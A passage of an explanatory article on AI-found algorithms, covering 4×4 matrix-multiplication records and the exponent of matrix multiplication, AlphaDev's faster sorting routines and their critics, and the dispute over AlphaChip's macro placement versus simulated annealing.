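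These methods, however, solve an easier problem. Winograd's identity holds only if x2y2 = y2x2, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices. A program therefore can't apply it to blocks and repeat the saving at every level, as it can with the methods of Strassen, AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve. The objection is still right for a single pair of 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, where 48 is not the lowest count.

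| Method | Multiplications for 4×4 | Where it works | Exponent when applied to blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | Any numbers | 3 |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | Any numbers | 2.8074 |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Modulo 2 | 2.7773 |
| AlphaEvolve and its rational version | 48 | Complex numbers; fractions in the later version | 2.7925 |
| Winograd | 48 | Numbers whose order doesn't matter | Can't use blocks |
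| Waksman | 46 | The same, if division by 2 is possible | Can't use blocks |

As of late 2026, the record for a method that works on blocks of real or complex matrices is still 48 multiplications. Epoch AI lists finding a method with 47 as an unsolved problem and thinks it unlikely that 48 is the minimum. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduces the rounding errors of the 48-multiplication method but uses more operations in total. According to the University of Lille, the number of operations, including additions, grows as about 9.2·N^2.79 in this version, compared with 7.4·N^2.79 in the version that uses the fewest.

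### The exponent for very large matrices

Theorists also study how slowly the number of operations can grow as matrices become arbitrarily large. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of N that methods can approach. The product has N² entries to compute, so ω is at least 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

A record for small matrices gives only a weak upper bound on ω. AlphaTensor's 2.778 and AlphaEvolve's 2.7925 were well above the best bound, which was already about 2.37. That bound comes from the laser method, which proves that fast algorithms exist but doesn't produce a practical one.

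Progress by this route had become very slow. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. The laser method leads to an optimisation problem in which every valid solution proves an upper bound on ω. They solved a larger version than anyone had before, with 7 million adjustable numbers instead of about 25,000. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, produced about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve obtained the rest by improving the optimisation program. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* used the same approach to lower the bound slightly further, to 2.37115924.

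By then OpenAI had gone much lower by a different route. Its AI-generated proofs gave an upper bound of 2.258 in late September 2026 and 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned the second proof into an explicit method. It starts with a trick for multiplying one polynomial A, in a variable z, by many others, P₁, P₂ and so on. Instead of computing A·P₁ and A·P₂ separately, the method computes A·(P₁ − zP₂), A·(P₂ − zP₃) and so on, for c multiplications in all. It then multiplies the second result by z, the third by z², and so on, and adds everything up. The terms in the middle cancel, leaving

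A·P₁ − z^c·A·P_(c+1)

If c is large enough, these two products occupy separate ranges of powers of z. The method can therefore read off A·P₁ and use it to recover the others one at a time, which gives c + 1 products from c multiplications. But the inputs are now slightly longer, which cancels the gain. The improvement comes from fitting part of one more product into the unused powers of z between the two remaining products.

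Pass repeats the trick in many variables and converts the result into a formula for multiplying blocks, like Strassen's. For a given c, the exponent can get as close as desired to

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the whole expression approaches 9/4. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extends the bound to other number systems and proves that these ingredients can't produce a lower one.

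On November 24, OpenAI proved that no other method can do better either, so ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem limits how far these networks can be compressed, and enough rounds would pass that limit, a contradiction. OpenAI also produced a version of the exponent theorem for the proof checker Lean.

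The theorem rules out a 4×4 block method with 22 multiplications, because its exponent would be log₄ 22, or about 2.23, which is below 9/4. A method with 47 multiplications would have an exponent of about 2.777, well above 9/4, so the theorem does not settle the 4×4 record.

### Speed on a real chip

A lower exponent doesn't necessarily make any real computation faster. Pass calls the 9/4 method "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would save time only on matrices far larger than any computer could handle.

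A circuit that uses fewer multiplications can be slower, even for small matrices. *AlphaEvolve-Based Rank-48 Algorithm for 4×4 Real-Valued Matrix Multiplication* (Napoli, 2026) presents a circuit for the 48-multiplication method. It needed less hardware than the school method for numbers longer than about 40 bits, but the school method was faster and used less power. A method that uses more multiplications can also be faster. GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision* (2026) describes a method from ETH Zurich that replaces one large matrix multiplication with dozens of others. On an NVIDIA B300, it runs up to 83 times as fast as the built-in high-precision routine because it uses the part of the chip designed for four-bit numbers.

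Fawzi and colleagues had allowed for this in 2022 by changing AlphaTensor's reward. Whenever the agent found a correct method, the program ran it on the target chip and subtracted a multiple of the running time from the score. They tested the resulting methods on matrices of width 8,192, divided into 16 blocks. *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (2022) reports that these methods were 10–20% faster than the commonly used ones on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and a Google TPU v2.

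These methods used the same number of multiplications as Strassen's but more additions. They were still faster because the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, could combine their operations more efficiently. The advantage was partly specific to the hardware, and methods tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

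## How did AlphaDev find faster sorting code?

AlphaDev, which DeepMind published in June 2023, is an AlphaZero-style agent that writes short programs one machine-level instruction at a time. Its best-known programs sort three, four or five numbers. AlphaDev searches for programs that are correct and run quickly on real processors, whereas AlphaTensor mostly looked for ways to use fewer multiplications, which doesn't always save time.

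### Assembly code and short sorts

Programmers usually write in languages such as C++, and a compiler translates their code into assembly instructions, the small steps that a processor carries out. The processor keeps the values it is working on in registers, a handful of very fast storage slots. Short sorting routines for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, rely on three kinds of instruction:

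- A move copies a value from one place to another, for instance from memory to a register.
- A comparison records which of two values is larger.
- A conditional move copies a value only if the last comparison had a particular result.

A program can also contain jumps, which send the processor to a different part of the code depending on the last comparison. Processors predict which way a jump will go and lose time when the prediction is wrong, which happens often when the items are in random order. *Branchless* code avoids this delay by using conditional moves instead of jumps.

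Code for sorting a long list usually splits it into shorter and shorter pieces, then uses a special routine for pieces of only a few items. That routine runs so often that making it even slightly faster can reduce the total time.

The usual branchless routine is a *sorting network*, a fixed sequence of comparators. Each comparator compares the items in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. This takes four assembly instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. Sorting three items takes three comparators, or 12 instructions, plus three to load the items from memory and three to store them. This total of 18 instructions was the human benchmark for AlphaDev. The approach was already well known. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) had used code generated from sorting networks to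 speed up Quicksort, a standard method for sorting long lists.

### AssemblyGame

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned programming into a single-player game called AssemblyGame. The player starts with an empty program, and each move adds one instruction to the end. The state consists of the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program runs on a set of test inputs.

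The reward depends on how well the program sorts the test inputs and on either its length or its measured running time. The game ends after a limited number of moves. A program that sorts correctly but too slowly counts as a loss.

One wrong instruction can ruin a program, for instance by overwriting the only copy of an item. To make the game easier, the researchers removed illegal moves, such as comparing two memory locations, and moves that only produce the same program with its registers in a different order. AlphaDev uses AlphaZero's search and a network with one part that processes the program and another that processes the register and memory contents. Training took at most two days, with up to 16 TPU cores training the network and 512 copies of the agent playing games.

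### Rewarding speed

A program's length is much easier to measure than its speed, and it is a good proxy for speed in branchless code. Among correct branchless programs for three to seven items, Mankowitz and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.98 between length and running time. This relationship does not hold when programs contain jumps. For routines that accept up to five items, the correlation was −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster. For such routines, the researchers based the reward on measured running time, or latency, which is also only a proxy for speed in everyday use.

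To measure latency, the researchers timed each program on 10,000 random inputs, using ten machines during training and 100 for the final results. They then took the fifth percentile, meaning that only 5% of the measurements were faster. Other work on a machine can slow a program down but hardly ever speeds it up, so the lowest times are closest to the program's own speed. The result is for a program running almost undisturbed, and the same program may run more slowly on a busy server.

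AlphaDev's value network has two outputs. One predicts the reward for correctness, and the other predicts latency and is trained on measured times. This worked much better than a single output. It also let the search use predicted latencies instead of timing every program it considered, so AlphaDev needed to time less than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

### What AlphaDev found

When the reward was for short programs, Mankowitz and colleagues obtained these lengths:

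| Routine | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 items | 18 instructions | 17 |
| Exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 items | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 items | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 items | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 items | 115 | 63 |

The last three routines first check how many items there are. The human versions then jump to a separate sorting network for that number. AlphaDev's routine for up to four items instead sorts the first three and, if there is a fourth, inserts it with a simplified routine. The routines saved less in time than in length. In separate runs that rewarded low latency, AlphaDev's three variable-length routines took 3.9%, 5.3% and 5.8% less time than the human ones.

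A variant that used MuZero's learned model saved three, two and one instructions on sorts of six, seven and eight items.

The researchers also tested whether they needed a learning agent. They built AlphaDev-S, which makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that improve its score, and gave it at least as much computing time as AlphaDev. Starting from an empty program, AlphaDev-S tried up to 31 trillion programs, compared with at most 12 million for AlphaDev, but never found the shortest fixed-length sorts or any working variable-length ones. When it started from a good sorting network, it matched AlphaDev on fixed-length sorts of three, four and five items and used less computing power, so random changes to existing human code would have been enough for those sorts. AlphaDev still did better on the variable-length routines, where AlphaDev-S could not optimize latency directly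 because measuring every change would have taken too long.

### The swap move

AlphaDev saved an instruction when sorting three items, A, B and C, with a trick that the researchers call the swap move. The sorting network's first comparator puts the last two items in order, so that B ≤ C. The second compares A with C and puts the larger in third place. The last compares the smaller, min(A, C), with B, so the first item in the output is min(A, B, C).

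Since B ≤ C, however, C can never be smaller than both A and B, and min(A, B) gives the same answer. AlphaDev's program compares A directly with B:

- If A ≤ B, the first item is A and the second is B.
- If A > B, the first item is B and the second is min(A, C).

For example, the first comparator changes 3, 2, 1 into 3, 1, 2, so A = 3, B = 1 and C = 2. The third item is max(3, 2) = 3. Because A > B, the first item is 1 and the second is min(3, 2) = 2.

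The ordinary network needs an extra copy of min(A, C) because the last comparator may overwrite one copy while it still needs the other. AlphaDev's program still has the original A in a register, so it computes the smallest item as min(A, B) and leaves out the copying instruction. This works only if B and C are already in order. If A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1, for example, min(A, B) is 2, but the smallest item is 1.

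A similar *copy move* saves an instruction in a network for eight items. At one point in that network, a fourth item D is never smaller than min(A, C), so the program can compute min(A, C) instead of min(A, C, D).

*AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) compares these tricks to AlphaGo's "move 37", a surprising move that helped it beat Lee Sedol. The comparison is generous for a saving of one instruction, though someone reading the last two comparators in the ordinary way would not notice the saving.

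### What the 70% and 1.7% measure

DeepMind contributed the routines to libc++, the C++ library of LLVM, an open-source project that makes compilers and related tools. Mankowitz and Michi reported that sorting became up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 items. Both figures compare the new routines with libc++'s old ones, which used jumps. Detailed results from Mankowitz and colleagues show how the running time changed:

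| Data and number of items | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integers, 5 items | −70.87% | −61.01% | −69.68% |
| 32-bit integers, 262,144 items | −0.97% | −1.69% | No significant change |
| 64-bit integers, 5 items | −70.97% | −59.10% | −73.73% |
| 64-bit integers, 262,144 items | −1.27% | −0.48% | −2.78% |
| Floating-point numbers, 5 items | −71.12% | −59.21% | −78.60% |
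| Floating-point numbers, 262,144 items | +1.22% | −1.55% | −0.80% |

The tests with five items mostly measure the short routine. In a long sort, that routine takes only a small part of the running time, so even a large improvement to it has little effect on the total. On the Intel processor, long sorts of floating-point numbers became slightly slower.

Most of the 70% speedup probably came from removing jumps, which programmers already knew how to do. For four items, AlphaDev's program was no shorter than the human sorting network, yet the new libc++ routine took 57–75% less time than the old one.

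### The libc++ change since 2022

In *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, Gelmi (2022) submitted the routines to LLVM in January 2022, well over a year before DeepMind announced AlphaDev. The LLVM description already credited reinforcement learning. Klauser (2022) merged the change on April 8.

Because libc++ has to work on many kinds of processors, DeepMind translated AlphaDev's assembly into C++. For sorting five items, DeepMind used a 43-instruction program instead of the shortest, 42-instruction one because the longer program led to more efficient C++.

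LLVM developers simplified the sorting functions in August 2024, then undid the change in September because of a slowdown. They restored the simplification in October, reasoning that although it slowed small sorts, it fixed an earlier slowdown in larger ones.

A recent version of the LLVM code still contains the swap move, once in the routine for three items and three times in the one for five. The routine for four items is an ordinary network of five comparators. The library uses these routines only to sort built-in number types in ascending or descending order. It still uses code with jumps to sort text or to apply programmers' own comparison rules.

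### Hashing and number decoding

DeepMind also applied AlphaDev to hashing, which turns a key, such as a user name, into a number that helps a program find the matching data. According to Mankowitz and Michi, AlphaDev's code was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. DeepMind released it in 2023 through Abseil, an open-source C++ library. The *Nature* paper on AlphaDev mentions hashing only as a possible application, so the 30% figure lacks the detailed benchmarks given for sorting.

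AlphaDev also wrote a decoder for VarInt, a format that stores small numbers in fewer bytes. Seven bits of each byte hold data, and the eighth shows whether another byte follows. AlphaDev's decoder was about three times as fast as the human version for single values. One of its tricks was to use a single addition to both check and clear the eighth bit.

### Shorter and faster rivals

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had searched about 10^32 programs and proved that none shorter than 17 instructions could sort three items. In July 2023, Neri's *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* gave two counterexamples: a 14-instruction program that uses a loop, and a 15-instruction program with no jumps. The second program combines three comparison results into a number, then looks up each item's position in a small table. The 17-instruction minimum therefore holds only for branchless programs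 with a restricted set of instructions.

Neri also wrote an ordinary three-comparator network in C++. AlphaDev's routine took 6–29% longer in Neri's tests, depending on the compiler and processor, even though recent compilers turned the C++ code into 18 instructions. Neri thought it very likely that someone had written this version before.

In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) found similar programs without a neural network. Their method builds programs one instruction at a time and tracks what each partial program does to every ordering of the items. If two partial programs have the same effect, it keeps only one. It also discards programs that have erased an item. In its fastest setting, it drops programs that have made less progress than the best program one instruction shorter, but this can miss solutions.

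| Method | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullrich and Hack, on one ordinary computer | 0.097 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |
| AlphaDev, on TPUs | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | About 17.5 hours |

Ullrich and Hack presented the work at CGO, a conference on code generation, in March 2025. Their search depends on knowledge about sorting that they built in by hand. None of the several general-purpose solvers they tried could handle four items, so AlphaDev's success at that size was not trivial.

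Slower, exhaustive searches confirmed that sorting three items takes at least 17 instructions in programs that use only moves, comparisons and conditional moves, with one spare register. (Ullrich and Hack count 11 because they leave out loading and storing.) Under the same restrictions, a two-week computation showed that four items need at least 28 instructions, so AlphaDev's tie with the human benchmark was the best possible result.

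Ullrich and Hack found 5,602 programs of the minimum length for sorting three items. The fastest finished their test in 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest in 10.9, even though they were the same length. AlphaDev's program took 6.7 milliseconds, and a simple handwritten C++ version took 6.6. Inside Quicksort, the differences were proportionally much smaller, with the best program taking 759 milliseconds and AlphaDev's taking 787.

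Using x86 instructions that directly find the smaller or larger of two values helped more. An ordinary sorting network built from these instructions took 5.3 milliseconds, and the best program Ullrich and Hack found with them took 4.6. DeepMind had excluded such programs when it chose AssemblyGame's moves.

Neither Neri nor Ullrich and Hack identify an earlier use of the swap move, so it may well have been new. But their results cast doubt on the broader claim that AlphaDev had found the fastest way to sort a few numbers.

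### What the tests prove

A program that only copies and compares numbers treats 10, 57, 900 the same way as 1, 2, 3. A finite set of tests can therefore prove that the program sorts every list of a given length, as long as the tests cover every possible ordering. Three distinct numbers have six orderings. Mankowitz and colleagues also included orderings in which some numbers are equal, which gave 13 test inputs for three numbers, 75 for four and 541 for five.

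Ullrich and Hack tested only distinct numbers, on the grounds that the order of equal items doesn't matter. That isn't enough to prove a program correct. Suppose someone takes a working program for three items and adds four instructions at the end:

1. Copy the first item, which is the smallest, to a spare register.
2. Overwrite the first item with the third.
3. Compare the copy with the second item.
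4. If the copy is smaller, put it back in first place.

With distinct numbers, the last step always corrects the error. But with 1, 1, 2, the comparison is a tie, so the program leaves the wrong number in first place and outputs 2, 1, 2. It therefore passes all six tests on distinct numbers but can't sort every list. The minimum lengths that Ullrich and Hack proved still hold, because a correct program must also pass those six tests, but some of their 5,602 programs could fail on ties.

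Another shortcut, testing only sequences of zeros and ones, can also fail. A sorting network that correctly sorts every such sequence will sort any input, so a network for four items needs only 16 tests. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction assembly program that passes all 16 but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. The shortcut relies on comparators, but the separate conditional moves in an assembly program can combine values in other ways. For larger sorts, the researchers restricted the moves and proved that the shortcut was then valid. For eight items, this reduced the number of tests from 545,835 to 256.

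Even the full set of tests covers only the assembly program, so the C++ translation in libc++ needs its own tests. The proof also assumes that comparisons are consistent, but custom comparison rules may not be. LLVM withdrew a different sorting optimization from a 2023 release because inconsistent rules could make it read memory outside the list. AlphaDev's routines don't use custom rules.

For many other programs, nobody can test every case. Mankowitz and colleagues checked the VarInt decoder on 80 inputs that covered common uses, which is good evidence that it works but not proof.

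## Can reinforcement learning lay out a chip better than older methods?

AlphaDev could run a sorting program and time it within moments, but engineers learn how good a chip layout is only after their software has completed the rest of the design, which can take days. AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement-learning system for chip layout, therefore trains on a rough estimate of quality. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its chips and calls them superhuman. In outside tests on public designs, however, an optimisation method from the 1980s usually produced shorter wiring with far less computing.

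### What a floorplan decides

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and compute cores, and lay out each one separately. A block can contain several hundred *macros*, which are large ready-made components such as memories. It can also contain millions of *standard cells*, the small logic gates that fill the space around the macros. A *netlist* records which components each wire must connect. The disputed part of floorplanning is deciding where the macros go.

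Software then places the standard cells, adds the network that distributes the clock signal, routes the wires and makes final adjustments. Engineers learn the block's power use, total wire length and timing only at the end. Two timing measures come up throughout the dispute. Worst negative slack (WNS) is the time by which the slowest signal misses its deadline, and total negative slack (TNS) adds up the misses across the block.

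Engineers can wait up to 72 hours for the tools to evaluate one placement, according to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021). At that rate, 1,000 trials would take about eight years, so a learning program needs a faster way to score placements.

The usual shortcut is half-perimeter wirelength. For each connection, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points it joins and adds the rectangle's width to its height. For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8. The program can add up these estimates quickly, but they leave out the detours wires make around obstacles and each other.

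### How AlphaChip places macros

Google's researchers introduced the method in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and published it in *Nature* the following year. It treats each block as a single-player game. The state describes the netlist, the macros placed so far and the macro to place next. A move puts that macro on a cell of a grid. Once all the macros are down, a simpler program places the standard cells in clusters, treating connections as springs that pull components together and pushing overlapping components apart. The reward is 0 until this point, and then

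R = −wirelength − λ·congestion − γ·density

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues worked out how Google's released code calculates these terms in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Wirelength is the average half-perimeter estimate, scaled to the size of the block. Density is the average crowding in the fullest 10% of grid cells, and congestion is the average demand for wiring space in the worst 5%. The total without the minus signs is called the *proxy cost*, and lower is better.

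The weights λ and γ strongly affect how much wirelength contributes to the proxy cost. The *Nature* paper set both to 0.01, the released code used 0.5 for congestion and 1 for density, and Google engineers advised Cheng and colleagues to use 0.5 for both. One layout from Cheng and colleagues had a wirelength of 0.098, a density of 0.873 and a congestion of 2.331. Its proxy cost is 1.70 with both weights at 0.5 and 0.13 with both at 0.01, and wirelength's share of the cost rises from 6% to 75%.

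AlphaChip processes the netlist with a graph neural network. The network computes a representation of each connection from the two components it joins, then updates each component with the average of its connections' representations. Repeating these steps spreads information further through the netlist. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained the network to predict the reward for 10,000 finished placements, then used it as the first stage of a policy network and a value network. The policy network assigns a probability to each cell of a grid of up to 128 × 128 cells, and illegal positions get a probability of zero.

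The program trains with proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method. It places all the macros by sampling moves from the policy network, receives the score, and adjusts the network to make the moves from better-than-expected placements more likely. It trains first on a set of practice blocks (pre-training), then continues on the block that needs a layout (fine-tuning).

AlphaChip uses game-style reinforcement learning without AlphaZero's tree search. It doesn't compare continuations before it places a macro, and its policy network learns from final scores rather than a search's visit counts. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, which gave the system its name in 2024, likens it to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but the resemblance is that it treats the task as a game. Other researchers have since added look-ahead. *RollPlace* (2026) uses Monte Carlo rollouts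 to improve macro placements, though it simplifies the problem by minimising wirelength and ignoring overlaps.

DeepMind applied AlphaZero itself to a different chip-design task, choosing the logic gates in a circuit and how to connect them. Its researchers first trained "circuit neural networks", whose nodes become gates and whose edges become wires, and refined the results with simulated annealing, which makes random changes. Google DeepMind reported that this combination won the IWLS 2023 programming contest and found the best solution to 82% of the problems. The team also used AlphaZero to improve circuits but gave no separate figures for it, so the contest result provides little evidence about tree search.

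### Google's evidence

The main table in the *Nature* paper compares three layouts for each of five blocks of Google's TPU chips. One came from AlphaChip, one from human engineers using commercial tools, and one from RePlAce, an academic program that spreads components out as if they were electric charges. Lower values are better for every measure in the table.

| Block | WNS in picoseconds (AlphaChip / human / RePlAce) | TNS in nanoseconds | Wirelength in metres |
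|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 / 136 / 374 | 23.3 / 47.6 / 233.7 | 51.29 / 51.12 / 52.14 |
| 2 | 59 / 75 / 97 | 170 / 98.1 / 6.6 | 59.11 / 62.92 / 61.07 |
| 3 | 11 / 18 / 193 | 2.2 / 0.2 / 3.9 | 20.80 / 20.74 / 18.84 |
| 4 | 52 / 58 / 58 | 0.7 / 17.9 / 11.2 | 28.50 / 29.16 / 27.37 |
| 5 | 68 / 107 / 156 | 141.0 / 97.2 / 254.6 | 36.59 / 37.99 / 31.83 |

AlphaChip had the best WNS (worst negative slack) on every block. It beat the human engineers on TNS (total negative slack) for two blocks and on wirelength for three, while RePlAce had the shortest wires on three. Mirhoseini and colleagues described AlphaChip's layouts as superior or comparable to human ones in all key metrics. They said the human effort took months, while AlphaChip needed at most six hours of fine-tuning per block after 48 hours of pre-training on 20 other blocks.

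Google also cites its products as evidence. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor. The paper also describes a blind study from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final metrics, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. The vendors' licences prohibited a public comparison, so nobody outside Google can examine the layouts.

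MediaTek, a large Taiwanese chip designer, has extended AlphaChip for its own products. In a statement published by Google DeepMind, MediaTek mentions combining the method with "the industry's best practices" but gives no measurements, so AlphaChip's share of any improvement is unknown.

### The first challenges

The earliest challenge came from a group of Google researchers, who argued in *Stronger Baselines* that the *Nature* paper had compared AlphaChip with a weak version of simulated annealing. Simulated annealing starts with a complete layout and repeatedly swaps or shifts macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout's score and occasionally accepts one that worsens it, which helps it escape from layouts that no single change can improve. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, reports that the group ran tests on 20 TPU blocks and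 17 public circuits, and that its improved annealing usually beat AlphaChip on the same score in less time.

Google refused to publish the paper. Goldie and colleagues write that an internal committee found that the experiments did not support its conclusions, and that their own scripts gave much better AlphaChip results than the paper reported. They add that Markov co-wrote the paper and did not disclose this when citing it as a separate evaluation.

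Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, carried out the first detailed outside test. They used three public processor designs, Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324), and built each in 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre technology. They ran commercial software on every layout through the routing stage.

Simulated annealing achieved a lower proxy cost than Google's code in four of the six cases and shorter routed wires in five. Google's code had better total negative slack (TNS) in four. On the two larger designs, human experts' layouts beat Google's code on the final metrics. Annealing also had the lower proxy cost on all 17 public circuits that the Google critics had used.

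Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng and colleagues had tested a weakened AlphaChip. Cheng's team had trained it from scratch, which Goldie's team compared to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. The test used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. The available training curves suggested that several runs had stopped too early. The chip designs also differed from Google's, which used technology below 7 nanometres, where wires become congested at lower densities.

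Another criticism was that Google's code uses a rough placement from commercial software when it groups standard cells into clusters, a step that the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. Cheng and colleagues found that using this placement led to wires 7–10% shorter than when they stacked all the components at one point. Goldie and colleagues objected that stacking the components produced useless clusters. When they left out the placement on a TPU block, wirelength was 5,133, compared with 5,176 with it. Later evidence favours Google on this point, because the rough placement no longer helped when Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiment with newer code and a 7-nanometre design.

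### A second test with Google's checkpoint

Google released a pre-trained version of AlphaChip in 2024, which allowed a fairer test. Cheng and colleagues reported one in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which an IEEE journal accepted in December 2025. They changed the experiment to address each main objection:

| Objection to the 2023 test | Updated test |
|---|---|
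| No pre-training | Fine-tuned Google's checkpoint, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| 26 experience collectors and 8 graphics processors | 256 collectors, still 8 graphics processors |
| Training stopped too early | Up to 400 iterations instead of 200, with repeats of failed runs |
| Outdated technology | Added an academic 7-nanometre process and Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane |

They kept eight processors because a 2022 paper by Google researchers had recommended that setup. The paper also indicated that extra collectors mainly save time.

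They also strengthened the annealing program. It now runs 80 searches in parallel and pauses nine times to replace them all with copies of the best eight. The new version uses a quarter as many processors as the earlier one.

Annealing had a lower proxy cost than the checkpoint in six of the nine combinations of design and technology, and shorter routed wires in seven. The checkpoint had better total negative slack (TNS) in five according to the detailed results, although the number given in the paper's text is six. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest routed wires in eight of the nine. Human experts beat the checkpoint overall on five of the six versions of the two larger designs.

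The methods differed much more in the computing they used. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, fine-tuning the checkpoint took 64 hours on a server with eight graphics processors and five other servers that collected experience. Annealing took 11 hours on one server. The Cadence program took 20 minutes. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

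The result on Google's Ariane design is harder to dismiss as a mistake in running AlphaChip, because the checkpoint reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's published reference run. Annealing reached 0.750, with wires an estimated 14% shorter. On a version of the design enlarged to 532 macros, annealing's wires were an estimated 12% shorter. Google's file lacks the information needed for full routing, so these comparisons don't include timing or power.

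On the ordinary version of Ariane, AlphaChip reached a good layout about as quickly from scratch as from the pre-trained checkpoint, whereas the 2022 Google paper had reported a fivefold difference. On the 532-macro version, however, AlphaChip learned successfully only with pre-training. Training was also unpredictable. One run could succeed and another fail to learn, even with the same design, machine and random seed.

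Reinforcement learning may still have an untested advantage when combined with DREAMPlace, a newer program that Goldie and colleagues now recommend for placing the standard cells. Cheng and colleagues left DREAMPlace out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the method in the *Nature* paper, not a combination with other tools that already worked well.

### Markov's charges and *Nature*'s investigation

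In a meta-analysis first released as a preprint in June 2023, Markov compared the *Nature* paper with the two critical studies. Without running new experiments, Markov concluded that the paper's method had not improved on existing ones.

Some of its criticisms concern the algorithm. AlphaChip places macros one at a time and can't move an earlier one when a later one fits badly, while annealing can keep rearranging them. AlphaChip also restricts macros to a coarse grid. On one public circuit, the critics inside Google measured a wirelength of 44.1 for AlphaChip and 27.5 for RePlAce, which has no such restriction.

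Markov also questioned the comparison with human engineers. AlphaChip's reward contains no measure of timing, yet the clearest gains in the *Nature* paper were in WNS. Timing often depends on a few signal paths, so small changes to a layout can change it greatly. In the updated assessment, TNS ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds across nine training runs on one design, while power varied by less than 1%. With that much variation in timing, a single pair of layouts for each of five blocks is weak evidence of an improvement. Markov added that the six-hour figure leaves out pre-training, though one pre-trained network can serve many blocks.

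The most serious charge was misconduct. Markov alleged cherry-picking and likely overlap between training and test blocks, and cited fraud allegations in a lawsuit by a researcher Google had dismissed. Goldie and colleagues denied all of this and wrote that Markov offered no evidence. They quoted a Google investigator's court declaration that the researcher had admitted having no evidence of fraud. They also noted that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Markov had suggested that Google might use inferior layouts in unimportant parts of its chips just to support its research. Goldie and colleagues called this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers had needed a long time to trust the layouts.

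On September 20, 2023, *Nature* attached an editor's note to the paper, warning that the paper's performance claims "have been called into question". A commentary that had accompanied the paper was retracted by its author. According to Goldie and colleagues, the investigation ended in April 2024, and an editor wrote to them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". That September, *Nature* published an addendum by the paper's authors and removed the note.

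The journal concluded that the paper needed no correction, but that doesn't settle whether AlphaChip is better than simulated annealing. Markov objected that the addendum's new results covered only one more private TPU block, and that Google had released the checkpoint without its training data. Without that data, outsiders can't check whether a design used to test the model was also used to train it.

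### How well the proxy cost predicts a good chip

A lower proxy cost is useful only if it leads to a better finished chip. To test this, Cheng and colleagues ranked AlphaChip's layouts of Ariane by proxy cost and by each final metric. They compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Final metric | 2023: 15 layouts, 45 nm | Updated: 30 layouts, 7 nm |
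|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.257 | 0.402 |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| WNS | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| TNS | 0.048 | 0.090 |

A coefficient of 0.402 means that in about 70% of pairs of layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost also had shorter wires. In the updated test, the one with the lower proxy cost had better TNS in about 55% of pairs, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

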